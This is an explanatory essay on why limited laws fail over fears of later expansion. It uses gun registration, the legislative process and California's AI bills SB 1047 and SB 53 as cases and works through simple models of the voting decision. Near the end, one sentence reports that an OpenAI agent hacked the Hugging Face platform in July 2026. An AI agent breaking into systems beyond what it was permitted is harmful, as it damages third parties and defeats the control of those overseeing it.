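# Why limited laws stall: the fear that successors will expand them

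## What does it mean for a limited law to fail because of what it might become?

A limited law is a statute whose duties, coverage and enforcement are deliberately small. It can fail even when most legislators find it acceptable, because enough of them expect someone to expand it later. For example, a gun owner may not mind being on a government list, and may even think the list would help the police, but still oppose gun registration because it would make confiscation easier.

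In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2002, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh asks how gun registration could make confiscation more likely, even though the two are different policies. Without a register, a government that wanted to confiscate guns would have to search every home, rely on informers or accept low compliance. Searching every home would cost a great deal and annoy even people who own no guns. It would also be illegal, since the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids general searches. With a register, the police would know which homes to visit, and a magistrate might accept an entry in it as grounds for a search warrant. Registration could therefore make confiscation more likely by making it cheaper to carry out, even if nobody changed their mind about whether it is right.

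Volokh lists six routes from gun registration to confiscation, including a change in public attitudes and a fall in the number of gun owners, and finds only the two that involve cheaper or easier enforcement fairly plausible. History gives the worry some support. Confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, and Pete Shields, the founder of the campaign group Handgun Control, Inc., described registration as a preliminary step. But Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure the registers helped cause the confiscations, and this list leaves out any place that registered guns without later confiscating them. In *Slippery Slope June*, a later series of posts based on the article, Volokh notes that the Supreme Court ruled confiscation unconstitutional in 2008, after the article came out, though the vote was five to four and the ruling may have left room for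 confiscating particular kinds of weapon.

Objections like the gun owner's are slippery slope arguments. In Volokh's definition, a person making such an argument likes or at least tolerates step A, opposes step B, and worries that adopting A will materially raise the chance that other people adopt B. Critics often reply that a legislature can tell A from B and stop before B. Volokh agrees, but the person who worries about B will not be the one deciding, so the strength of the objection depends on where later voters, legislators and judges are likely to draw the line.

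### Three options and three camps

Every dispute of this kind has three possible outcomes. The legislature may keep the status quo, pass the limited law, or pass a broad law, meaning a statute on the same subject with wider coverage or stronger powers. For guns, these outcomes are no register, a register, and confiscation. Expansion moves a limited law toward a broad one. It includes any later widening of the law's coverage, duties, penalties or uses, whether by amendment, agency rule, court ruling or imitation elsewhere. Successors are the people who would expand the law, namely the legislators, executives, agency heads and judges who control it after those who passed it.

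Opponents of the broad law want to keep it from ever passing, and some of them could accept the limited one. Moderate sponsors want the limited law and intend to stop there. Advocates of the broad law will usually accept the limited one if they can get nothing more.

If everyone's preferences stayed fixed, the moderates would have little to fear. Volokh imagines a vote on police cameras on street lamps. About 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want cameras but no face recognition and no permanent archive of the tapes, and 30% want cameras with both. The moderates can vote with the enthusiasts to install the cameras, then with the skeptics to keep out face recognition and the archive, so the middle option stays in place.

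It stops holding if the first vote changes how people cast the second. Some of the skeptics may object only to the price. Once the city has bought the cameras, they may decide it might as well get full use of them, and the moderates lose the allies they were counting on. A moderate who sees this coming may vote against the cameras from the start. Volokh calls the result the "slippery slope inefficiency." A majority thinks the limited law is good policy on its own, but it fails because enough of that majority fears the broad one. Whether such a vote is wise depends on how likely the broad law is and how bad it would be.

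Rejecting the limited law may make its opponents look obstinate to voters, and Volokh warns that the backlash could produce the law those opponents feared. Passing the limited law can also make a stronger one less likely, because registration might energize gun-rights groups and make them better at fighting further restrictions.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

In the United States, opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one stage of the process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can examine in detail, and each committee's chair largely decides which ones get a hearing or a vote. A bill that leaves committee must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical words. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster, or refuse to let debate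 end, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress rarely gets the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto.

Few bills become law. In the first fourteen and a half months of the Congress that began in January 2025, members introduced 14,273 measures and enacted 79, or about one in 180, according to figures from the tracking service GovTrack reported by TribLive, a news site in western Pennsylvania. These figures somewhat understate what Congress does, because members often put the text of a small bill into a large one that has to pass, and each Congress tends to enact more in its second year. Even so, the previous Congress enacted only 274 measures in its full two years.

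The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. In his theory, a bill's fate depends much more on the vote needed to end a filibuster or override a veto than on the vote that completes a simple majority. The Senate that meets in January 2027 fits the theory. Democrats will hold 56 seats, enough to confirm nominees and pass budget measures but four short of the 60 that most legislation needs (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). Forty-one senators can block a bill, and President Trump keeps the veto until January 2029 (Mesa 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*).

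These hurdles make the fear of expansion powerful, because a handful of moderates who switch sides can be enough to sink a bill. They also make the fear less reasonable, at least where expansion would need a new act of Congress, since an amendment has to clear the same hurdles as the original law. Opponents can answer that agencies and courts do not need 60 votes to widen a law, and that the 60-vote rule could change. The rule is not in the Constitution, and Mesa notes that 51 senators could end it by setting a new precedent. If a broad law does pass, the hurdles will also protect it from repeal.

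Most bills die, so the failure of a limited bill is weak evidence of any particular cause. A crowded committee or a hostile president can kill it even if no one considered what it might become.

### Why a sponsor's promise does not settle the matter

A later legislature can amend an ordinary statute. Sponsors may be honest when they say they want only a register, but they cannot bind their successors, and everyone involved knows it. Economists and political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal fails because one side cannot make its promise about the future binding. The two sides may end up with no law even though both would prefer a limited law that was guaranteed to stay limited.

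Volokh leaves open how far informal arrangements can fill the gap. Interest groups last for decades and deal repeatedly with the same legislators and rival groups, so they may be able to strike bargains that unorganized voters could not, though a future legislature might overturn those bargains too. Constitutional rights offer stronger protection. Volokh argues that a right to own guns blocks some gun laws but can help others pass, because people who trust the courts to forbid confiscation have less reason to oppose a register.

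### The vocabulary of limited laws, with examples from AI

The same three options appear in disputes over frontier AI models, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes as the largest and most powerful AI systems in development. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, can afford to train them. A limited law typically requires those companies to publish a plan for avoiding catastrophes and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong.

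California has considered a broad AI safety bill and a limited one, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a new state agency. SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025, concentrates on disclosure. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Whether a bill counts as limited depends on what it is compared with. The law professor Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, calls even SB 1047 light-touch because it left the choice of safeguards to the companies.

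SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires developers to publish or file a description of how they manage catastrophic risks, but does not set a standard for managing them. It is also an incident-reporting law, which requires developers to tell an authority about specified harmful or dangerous events. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

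Three more terms concern who controls a law later on. Delegated rulemaking is when a statute lets an agency write binding rules that fill in or change the statute's details. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General redefine which companies counted as large developers. Preemption means that a higher government's law overrides lower governments' laws on the same subject. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have done this by banning state AI laws. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Salib notes that the proposed ban, for example, would have lasted ten years.

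### Sincere fear and borrowed argument

People who make slippery slope arguments do not always believe them. Volokh observes that some of them dislike both the limited law and the broad one. Because some of their listeners like the limited law and need a reason to vote against it, they say that it may be fine but will lead to something terrible. They would oppose the limited law just as firmly if there were no risk of expansion.

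Someone may also sincerely fear expansion but keep quiet about it, because it sounds petty to say that a proposal is good but that its backers must not be allowed a win. Volokh expects such people to claim instead that the limited law is bad on its merits. The public record of a debate can therefore mislead in both directions, since those who voice the fear most loudly may oppose the law regardless, and some who act on the fear never mention it.

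The fight over SB 53 shows how hard it can be to tell fear of a law's expansion from dislike of the law itself. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, wrote that AI companies opposed the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned lawmakers that they could be creating an AI version of CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, which began as a seemingly simple requirement and ended up tying up construction in long legal battles. That argument concerns what the bill might become, but a company that merely disliked paperwork would have had every reason to make the same comparison, and Albergotti's account of the companies' motives is a columnist's summary. Anthropic, a frontier developer facing the same supposed slope, supported the bill and said it would formalize what the leading companies already did.

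Other critics of limited AI bills barely mention expansion. Salib wrote about three commentators who favor targeted rules against AI catastrophes but oppose the targeted bills that legislators actually write. Salib says they objected mostly to vague terms, badly sized penalties and overstretched state enforcers. Their closest concern to expansion was that other states would follow with conflicting laws.

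To explain why a limited law failed, we have to distinguish opponents who sincerely feared its expansion from those who cited that fear but disliked the law itself. How they respond when the terms change is better evidence than what they say. Someone who fears only a broader law should soften once expansion becomes harder, for example when a drafter removes an agency's power to widen coverage, while someone who dislikes the limited law will find another objection. But this test is clear only if the bill's other terms stay the same. By September 2025, California's legislators had removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power from SB 53 to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the same round of changes, they also dropped mandatory audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Those two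 concessions reduced what the bill itself required, so an opponent who came around afterward might have been worried about expansion or might just have wanted a smaller bill.

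## When does it make sense to reject a law that is acceptable in itself?

Someone who would accept a limited law but dreads a broad one has to compare the risk of getting the broad law if the limited one passes with the risk of getting it if the limited one fails. Volokh says the decision depends on how much the person likes the limited law, how much they dislike the broad one, and how likely the limited law is to lead other people to support the broad one. Putting numbers on these three factors gives a simple test.

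### The test

Suppose having no law is worth 0 to the opponent, a limited law that stays limited is worth a, and the broad law is worth −b. Let p1 be the chance that the broad law is enacted if the limited law passes, and p0 the chance if the limited law fails.

If the limited law fails, the opponent expects −p0·b. If it passes, the opponent gains a with probability 1 − p1 and loses b with probability p1, which comes to a − p1(a + b). Passing the law is the better choice when the second sum is larger than the first, or

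p1 < (a + p0·b) / (a + b).

Suppose an opponent gains 2 from the limited law, would lose 10 from the broad one, and thinks the broad law has a 25% chance even if the limited one fails. They should reject the limited law if passing it would raise the chance of the broad one above 4.5/12, or 37.5%. At 40%, passing is worth −2.8 and rejecting is worth −2.5, so they should vote no on a law they like. At 35%, passing is worth −2.2, so they should vote yes.

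A moderate sponsor might gain 5 from the limited law, lose 4 from the broad one, and put the chance of the broad law at 10% if nothing passes. The threshold for the chance of expansion is then 5.4/9, or 60%, so the sponsor should support the limited law even if expansion is 50% likely. Two legislators can therefore agree that the limited law is good and that passing it leaves a 40% chance of the broad one, yet vote on opposite sides. Advocates of the broad law can make the same calculation, counting the broad law as a gain.

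The test leaves out time, which favors voting yes. If expansion takes fifteen years, the opponent benefits from the limited law until then, and a distant loss may count for less than a near one. The opponent's vote also flips between a 35% and a 40% chance of expansion, and nobody can forecast legislation that precisely. The test is therefore more useful for showing what a person would have to believe than for settling close cases.

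### Why the change in the odds matters

Subtracting p0 from both sides of the test gives the largest increase in risk that a person should tolerate:

p1 − p0 < (1 − p0) · a / (a + b).

For the opponent above, the limit is 12.5 percentage points. For the sponsor it is 50.

A high chance of expansion is not in itself a reason to vote no, though people often argue about whether expansion is likely. The table applies the test under different odds to the same opponent, who gains 2 from the limited law and loses 10 from the broad one.

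| Chance of the broad law if the limited law fails | Chance if it passes | Value of rejecting | Value of passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | −0.2 | −0.4 | Reject |
| 60% | 65% | −6.0 | −5.8 | Pass |
| 25% | 15% | −2.5 | 0.2 | Pass |

In the first row, the broad law will probably never pass, but the limited law makes it ten times as likely, which is enough to justify rejecting the limited law. In the second row, the broad law will probably pass whatever the opponent does. The opponent should accept the limited law there, because rejecting it barely lowers the risk.

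Even a small risk can justify rejecting a law that does little good. In *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh says that gun registration seems to have only a modest effect on crime, so gun-rights supporters could reasonably oppose it over even a small chance that it leads to confiscation. If the opponent in the example valued the limited law at 0.5 instead of 2, the tolerable increase in risk would fall from 12.5 points to less than 4. Shrinking a bill to reassure opponents can therefore fail if the cuts remove the parts they valued.

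In the third row, the limited law reduces the pressure for a broad one, perhaps because it satisfies most of the public. The opponent should then welcome it. Even a person who dislikes the limited law may do well to accept it. Suppose it is worth −1 to them instead of 2, but cuts the chance of the broad law from 25% to 10%. Passing it is then worth −1.9, while rejecting it is worth −2.5. The backlash that Volokh warns of also affects this comparison, because it raises p0.

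### How today's law changes tomorrow's bargain

The test takes the odds as given. Several formal models describe how passing a law changes what later legislators can do. In all of them, a law that passes stays in force as the status quo until a later legislature agrees on something else.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, Baron (1996) models a legislature that repeatedly sets the size of a program, such as an entitlement. The legislators want programs of different sizes and care about the future as well as the present. In each period of the model, as Zápal (2014) describes it in *Simple Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Spatial Legislative Bargaining*, a randomly chosen legislator makes a proposal. The legislature then votes between that proposal and the program last enacted, and the majority's choice becomes the status quo for the next period.

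Baron finds that the program can grow or shrink for a while but ends up at the size favored by the median legislator, who has as many colleagues wanting a larger program as a smaller one. Until then, legislators choose program sizes that limit what their successors can do. Suppose the median legislator wants a program of 50. If the current program is 70, a legislator who wants a small program can win the median's vote for anything down to 30, which is as far from 50 as 70 is. If the current program is 55, the same legislator can get no lower than 45. A legislator who wants a large program may therefore settle for 55 to protect it from deep cuts later. Zápal shows that a worked example in Baron's article is not an equilibrium, but finds the same motive for moderation in a nearly identical model.

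Baron's result gives little support to the fear of expansion. The program ends up at the median legislator's preferred policy whether the legislature starts with a limited law or none, so passing the limited law does not change the long-run outcome. If the median legislator wants the broad law, it will pass even if opponents block the limited one. But this holds only while the legislators and their preferences stay the same, and elections change both.

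Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, add an election. Their model has a proposer, such as a president or party leader, and a veto player, such as the legislator whose vote decides the outcome. The proposer is either a radical, who wants far more reform, or a reactionary, who wants far less. The first veto player is a centrist, who accepts or refuses the proposer's offer. An election may then replace either or both of them, and the centrist's successor may be a progressive or a conservative. The proposer in office after the election makes a second and final offer, which the current veto player accepts or refuses.

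In an invented example, laws fall on a scale from 0 to 12, and current law stands at 5. The reactionary wants 0, the conservative 4, the centrist 6, the progressive 8 and the radical 12. A veto player will accept any law at least as close to their own ideal as the current one. If the election brings in a radical and a progressive, they can move the law from 5 to 11, because 11 is as far above the progressive's ideal as 5 is below it. If the centrist had already agreed to a limited law at 7, the progressive would go no higher than 9, because 7 is only 1 point below their ideal.

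In this model, passing a limited law makes a later broad law milder. An opponent of reform who expects the next proposer to be a radical and the next veto player to be a progressive should therefore offer reform now, while a radical who expects the same should wait. Buisseret and Bernhardt prove that a reactionary will propose more reform than a radical if the radical is more likely than the reactionary to be the next proposer, the next veto player is more likely than not to be a progressive, and both proposers care enough about what happens after the election.

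Whether it makes sense to reject an acceptable law depends on how likely one side is to hold both positions. If the election splits them, the second proposer cannot move the law in the direction they want and whatever passed first remains, so each proposer has good reason to take what they can get now. Buisseret and Bernhardt note that one election in a parliamentary system often gives both positions to the same side, while an American president's party usually does badly in midterm elections. Control is therefore more likely to split in the United States, which weakens the case for rejecting an acceptable law there.

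### Reform to forestall larger reform

British Conservatives have several times passed reforms that seemed more likely to appeal to their opponents. In 1867 a Conservative government gave the vote to part of the working class. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite the historian G. D. H. Cole, who argued that the act delayed further reform for nearly 20 years. In 1958 another Conservative government opened the House of Lords to women and to appointed members without hereditary titles. Labour fought the bill, and Hugh Gaitskell complained that it made the chamber look more respectable while leaving its powers unchanged. Forty years later the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie wrote that reforms of that period had modernized the Lords enough to protect it from abolition.

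Gaitskell's speech shows that politicians at the time saw the danger of a small reform that preserves the institution. The other evidence is weaker. Cole and Tyrie judged these acts long after they passed, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. Buisseret and Bernhardt also picked the cases to illustrate their theory. Even on Cole's account, the 1867 act delayed further reform without preventing it, though a delay of 20 years may matter a good deal to an opponent.

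A veto player who looks ahead can concede too much. In the basic model, the first veto player considers only the current offer, but Buisseret and Bernhardt also consider a centrist who looks ahead. If this centrist fears that a radical and a progressive will soon take over, they may accept a stricter law than they would otherwise tolerate, because it leaves their successors less room to go further. A radical proposer can exploit that fear. The centrist can end up worse off for looking ahead because they cannot credibly commit to refusing an extreme offer.

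Baron's model and Buisseret and Bernhardt's both leave out the gun owner's main worry. In both, a law changes the starting point for later bargaining but does not change what people want or who holds power. Buisseret and Bernhardt acknowledge that real laws can change both, and give the example of Margaret Thatcher's policy of letting tenants buy their state-owned homes, which may have changed the tenants' views on redistribution. Volokh's register makes confiscation cheaper, so some voters who would have opposed it may come to favor it. Someone who fears expansion needs to point to an effect like these, because a limited law by itself can make a later broad one milder.

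### Why both sides can lose from stalemate

A legislator may also reject a limited law because it will be hard to repeal, even if nobody ever expands it. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study players whose preferences change over time. The simplest version has two players and two policies. At the start of each period, both players learn which policy they currently prefer and then vote. If they choose the same policy, it takes effect; otherwise, the previous policy continues.

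In an earlier draft, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) use public spending as an example. Fiscal conservatives and liberals may both want the government to spend more during a recession, but they disagree in normal times. Conservatives may refuse the increase then because they expect liberals to veto any cut once the economy recovers. Liberals may refuse cuts during a boom for the same reason.

In one case in the draft, the players' preferences clash in 34% of periods, but they vote for different policies in 77%. In many periods, then, they vote against each other even though both currently want the same thing. If the policy in force is the one neither wants, both lose. These figures come from assumed preferences, not from a real legislature, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. A player who expects the other side to block future changes has more reason to defend a favorable status quo, which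 in turn gives the other side more reason to do the same. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper show that sufficiently patient players may never reach an agreement, even if their preferences are almost identical.

Hurdles to legislation make this problem worse. In the 2011 draft, it disappears under simple majority rule, because a single pivotal voter can reverse the policy at any time, and it grows as more people have to consent. The Senate's 60-vote rule may therefore reassure a moderate about expansion but also give them a reason to vote no, since a mistake would be hard to undo. *Dynamic pivotal politics* (Dziuda and Loeper 2018) applies the same idea to models of lawmaking like Krehbiel's, so that legislators' votes depend partly on what they expect to happen later.

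Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is to set the default in advance. If the policy reverts to that default each period, today's vote no longer affects tomorrow's bargaining position, so both players can vote for what they currently want. Dziuda and Loeper take this as an argument for sunset clauses.

The fear of expansion can cause a similar loss. If the law in the first example needs the opponent's vote, a 40% chance of expansion leads the opponent to vote no. The opponent then expects −2.5, and the sponsor, who puts the chance of a broad law at 10% if nothing passes, expects −0.4. If the sponsor could guarantee that passing the limited law would not make the broad one any more likely, the opponent would expect −1 and the sponsor 4.1, by their own estimates. Both would be better off, but the sponsor cannot give that guarantee because it would not bind successors.

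This is a numerical example of Volokh's slippery slope inefficiency. The sponsor may still be able to save the bill by offering a concession. If the concession raised the limited law's value to the opponent from 2 to a little over 2.5, the opponent should accept the law even with a 40% chance of expansion.

A constitutional limit on the broad law can replace the missing guarantee. Suppose the courts recognize a right to own guns, and the chance of confiscation falls to 5% without a register and 8% with one. For the same opponent, passing the register is now worth about 1, while rejecting it is worth −0.5. The register still makes confiscation more likely, but the risk is now small enough for the opponent to accept.

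Volokh adds that how much this helps depends on how broad the right is and how much power each side has. The right could also lead judges or voters to see gun ownership as a protected freedom, and they might eventually abolish the register too. The sponsor of a register would then also have reason to fear a slippery slope, in their case toward fewer restrictions.

### Can we draw the line later?

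In *Paternalist Slopes*, Whitman and Rizzo note that many introductory logic textbooks class the slippery slope as a fallacy. The usual objection to slippery slope arguments is that we can adopt the good policy now and refuse the bad one later. Whitman and Rizzo reply, as Volokh does, that different people may be deciding by then.

Whitman and Rizzo follow the philosopher Bernard Williams in separating reasonable distinctions, which somebody can defend with a sensible argument, from effective ones, which people will respect in practice. A distinction can have one quality without the other, so people may sometimes respect an arbitrary line more than a well-argued one. Whitman and Rizzo give the example of taxes on unhealthy food, meant to help people resist temptation. Officials might begin with a low tax, but the theory behind it does not specify how much self-control the government should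 encourage, so later officials could keep raising the rate.

The reply shows that expansion is possible, but the test also requires that the limited law make it more likely. Successors who want a broad law may be able to pass one without a limited law to build on. They may also know more than today's opponents. If a limited law reveals a serious danger and successors pass a stronger law in response, the opponent may find the broad law less harmful to them than they had feared. An opponent who assumes that every later expansion will be a mistake overstates b.

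### Does the argument condemn every law?

Any law could conceivably lead to something terrible. Volokh's example is police departments. Creating one may lead to arming it, some armed officers may become willing to shoot innocent people, and the result may eventually be a police state. All of this has happened in some places, but we accept police departments anyway because we need them. Critics say that anyone who accepts one slippery slope argument will have to accept the next and end up rejecting government altogether.

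The objection is right about arguments that offer no estimates. Suppose a police department is a gain of 2 and a police state a loss of 1,000. If a police state were impossible without a police department, the department would fail the test at any risk above about 0.2%. Few people could confidently rule out a risk that small, and they could reject anything by imagining a large enough loss. But leaving a town without police might also lead to private militias and then to something just as bad, so p0 is not zero. When both choices carry a risk of disaster, we can't decide just by imagining the disaster and have to ask which choice makes it more likely.

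Volokh's definition helps here because it counts only first steps that materially raise the chance of the second. Whitman and Rizzo quote a similar standard from Colin Camerer and colleagues, who defend mild forms of paternalism. Camerer and colleagues would ask how far each policy change makes later policies more or less attractive, rather than avoid change altogether. Whitman and Rizzo accept that standard, though they worry much more about where paternalism leads.

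Meeting the standard requires some idea of how one law would lead to the other. Volokh suggests asking whether the first law would give the government information, tools, experience or legal powers that it lacks now, and which later policies those would make cheaper or easier to adopt. A gun register that contains only information the police already have does little to make confiscation cheaper, however strongly the register's opponents object to confiscation.

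## How does a limited law grow after it passes?

A later legislature can vote to expand a limited law, but a court, an agency or a change in prices can also widen it without a vote. Only expansion by vote has to get past the obstacles that stop most bills.

### The first law makes the second cheaper

Gun registration could lead to confiscation in this way. Volokh uses the street cameras to show how cost alone can change the result of a vote. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of the people who want either kind think they cost too much. An outright proposal for cameras with face recognition would fail with 42% of the vote, while plain cameras would pass with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, voters no longer object to the price, and face recognition passes with 60%.

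Experience with a limited law can also make it easier to expand. A state that runs a small school voucher program learns which schools to admit and how to supervise them, and voters who doubted that the state could manage a large program may be persuaded that it can. But if the small program fails, those voters will doubt the state even more, which can make a broader law harder to pass.

### Weak enforcement creates demand for stronger enforcement

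Volokh wrote an article defending red-light cameras, which photograph a car's license plate and its driver. Some readers pointed out that drivers could avoid tickets by wearing floppy hats and large sunglasses. Voters annoyed by the evasion might then support fining the car's owner, no matter who was driving, even if they would have thought that unfair before the cameras went up. Volokh did not mind this outcome but admitted he had overlooked it.

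In *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh gives a similar example with numbers. In his example, marijuana is legal and changing the law takes 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would get only 50%, but a mildly enforced one gets 60% and passes. Then 20% of voters, who never wanted a ban, decide that seeing people flout the law is worse than enforcing it strictly. Another 10%, who are happy with mild enforcement, stop supporting a strict ban. The strict ban now has 60% support and passes. Repeal would get only 50%, so the strict ban stays.

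Volokh gives the example of William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition because it would be hard to enforce. Once it was law, he accepted harsh enforcement, including warrantless wiretaps. Leaders may also prefer to increase enforcement because retreating would mean admitting a mistake.

A law's side effects can also create demand to expand it. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a cap on retail prices. Suppliers respond by producing less, and consumers may then vote to cap the prices that suppliers pay too.

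### Attitudes change, or each step looks too small to fight

Many people assume that if a law exists, the reasons for it are probably sound. Volokh points out that they may disagree about what those reasons were. Some people will take red-light cameras to mean that the government may photograph drivers who break traffic laws. Others will conclude that the government may record anything people do in public, which would also justify cameras on every street. As people forget the original debate, advocates of a new law can cite the old one for a broader principle than its sponsors intended.

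A law can also grow without anyone changing their mind. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, Volokh describes opponents who let a small extension pass to avoid looking like extremists, while supporters keep asking for more. This is especially likely if supporters can present the extension as closing a loophole. Volokh calls the effect plausible but far from certain, since it doesn't occur when opponents are more stubborn than supporters.

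The AI industry has shown little tolerance for small changes so far. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that technology companies were still quietly pushing back against SB 53 in 2025, although the bill was much weaker than SB 1047.

### The law changes who has political power

If Congress legalized marijuana but banned advertising for it, a large legal industry would probably develop and lobby to end the ban. Volokh gives this example in *Political Power Slippery Slopes* and adds that new agencies create a similar constituency, because their staff tend to favor broadening the laws they enforce.

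A law can also shrink the group that would resist its expansion. Suppose half of voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 52.5% against it. The legislature then requires costly safety classes for new buyers, which most current owners accept because the rule does not affect them. Over the years, the share of voters who own guns falls to 40%. The ban now has 53% support, even though opinion within each group has not changed. Volokh notes that the remaining owners might be more committed and fight harder, which would reduce the risk of expansion.

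Even a group that keeps all its members can lose influence if legislators think it is getting weaker. In 1991, after the House passed a gun-control measure called the Brady Bill, Representative Charles Schumer declared that the National Rifle Association's stranglehold on Congress was broken. Legislators rarely know how many votes a lobby can deliver, so they judge its strength partly by whether it won its last fight.

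### Courts stretch vague terms case by case

Rizzo and Whitman describe how a series of reasonable decisions can carry a law far from its original purpose. Suppose every case has a score from 0, where the law clearly should not apply, to 1, where it clearly should, and judges treat two cases as similar if their scores are less than 0.1 apart. A court applies the law to a case that scores 0.95, then follows that precedent in a case that scores 0.90. If each new case scores 0.05 lower than the one before, the eighteenth scores only 0.1, and the law now covers something that almost everyone would have excluded at the start.

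A limited law can grow through a series of decisions that each look sound when compared with the previous one. The error is to assume that because each decision resembles the one before it, the last must resemble the first. According to Volokh, Dutch courts began by declining to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients end their lives. They then did the same for patients who were suffering unbearably but not dying, and later for a 50-year-old woman whose suffering came from the death of her two sons.

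Courts sometimes go beyond even a clear limit. Volokh notes that some American courts took limited antidiscrimination statutes as a reason to create broader rules of their own, which applied to employers the statutes had exempted as too small.

Precedent can also narrow a law. If the first cases are ones where the law clearly should not apply, following those precedents can lead judges not to apply it in later cases where they should. Lawyers try to prevent drift in either direction with clear but arbitrary rules, though Rizzo and Whitman know of no method that always works.

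### An agency widens the law's coverage

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024, Dean Ball argued that an AI regulator would almost certainly expand its reach. Ball was a critic of SB 1047 and later advised the White House on AI.

The version of SB 1047 that Ball discusses would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's government to guard against AI catastrophes. Ball doubts that its employees would have enough to do. The FBI and the state's Attorney General would handle much of the response if AI models did start causing disasters, and otherwise the Division would have little to do except file the safety certifications that companies sent in. Its employees would want to prove their worth, so they would look for more for the Division to do.

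Suppose many parents then start homeschooling their children with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose students and lay off staff, and the teachers' unions, which are powerful in California, demand action. The unions want to know whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what they tell a child who asks how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority over these questions, but it is the state's expert on the models, and its budget could suffer if it refuses to help.

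The Division's employees go back to the certifications that companies have filed. Experts disagree about what counts as good safety practice, so the employees can easily find reasons to doubt a company's certification. The Division or the Attorney General can then send a stern letter, subpoena the company's records or sue. A judge will decide any lawsuit, but legislators may reward the Division with more staff and wider powers in the meantime.

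Delegated rulemaking would also have let the Division bring more models under the law on its own. SB 1047 covered new models only if they cost at least $100 million to train, but fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further, had no cost minimum. A fine-tuned version of a covered model fell under the law if the fine-tuning used enough computing power, and the Division could change that threshold at will. Ball saw nothing to stop it from setting the threshold low enough to cover almost any model used in education or legal services.

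### What Ball's argument needs

Ball explicitly assumes that over 10 to 20 years, AI will threaten the income of groups with political influence, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators will respond to pressure from those groups or from politicians who listen to them. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the argument also depends on the agency having time to spare, being able to use its powers for purposes unrelated to catastrophe, and being rewarded by legislators for doing so.

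The assumption that an agency responsible for frontier models would have spare time looks weaker than it did in 2024. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Such an agency would have had that hack to investigate.

The agency's power to reach beyond catastrophes depends partly on the courts. A judge could dismiss a lawsuit about catastrophic risk that was really meant to protect public schools. But a company might give in before then, because litigation is slow and expensive enough to bankrupt a young firm, as Ball points out in another post, *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. Ball also writes there that federal and state agencies have spent two decades stretching existing laws as far as they can, but does not name one. The story about the schools is invented, so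 it shows how expansion could happen but not how often it does.

A reader of Hyperdimensional objected in the comments that technology companies have political influence too, and would use lobbyists, donations and the threat of leaving California to make sure the Division did nothing. Ball answered that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any company that distributed a model in the state. But he agreed that the Division might end up serving the companies it was supposed to regulate, especially since their fees would pay its staff.

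Ball regards capture as another reason to oppose the agency, because capture harms competition. Capture also makes the original prediction less certain, since an agency controlled by the largest AI companies would be unlikely to attack them on behalf of teachers, though it might extend burdensome rules to their smaller rivals.

The other objection was that California might end up with a worse law if it had no agency. After a scandal involving AI, legislators would feel they had to act, and a law written in a panic could be broader than SB 1047 and just as open to political pressure. In terms of the test for rejecting a limited law, this reader thought p0, the chance of a broad law if the limited one fails, was high. Ball called the concern reasonable but thought much smaller measures than a permanent agency could reduce the risk.

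Ball's answer limits the argument to an agency that regulates only advanced AI models. Ball would leave narrow interventions to the Attorney General and other law enforcement, and had also argued for requiring developers of frontier models to report to the government. SB 53 created no new agency and left enforcement to the Attorney General, so Ball's argument applies much less to it than to SB 1047.

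One supporter of SB 1047 accepted nearly all of Ball's story but still wanted the bill. This reader had already expected the regulator to be captured, and thought protection against catastrophe was worth losing some innovation.

### A fixed threshold catches more firms over time

A statute can drift even when it uses a number whose meaning nobody can dispute, because the number's effect changes as technology gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for a fixed amount of computing cost about a third less each year.

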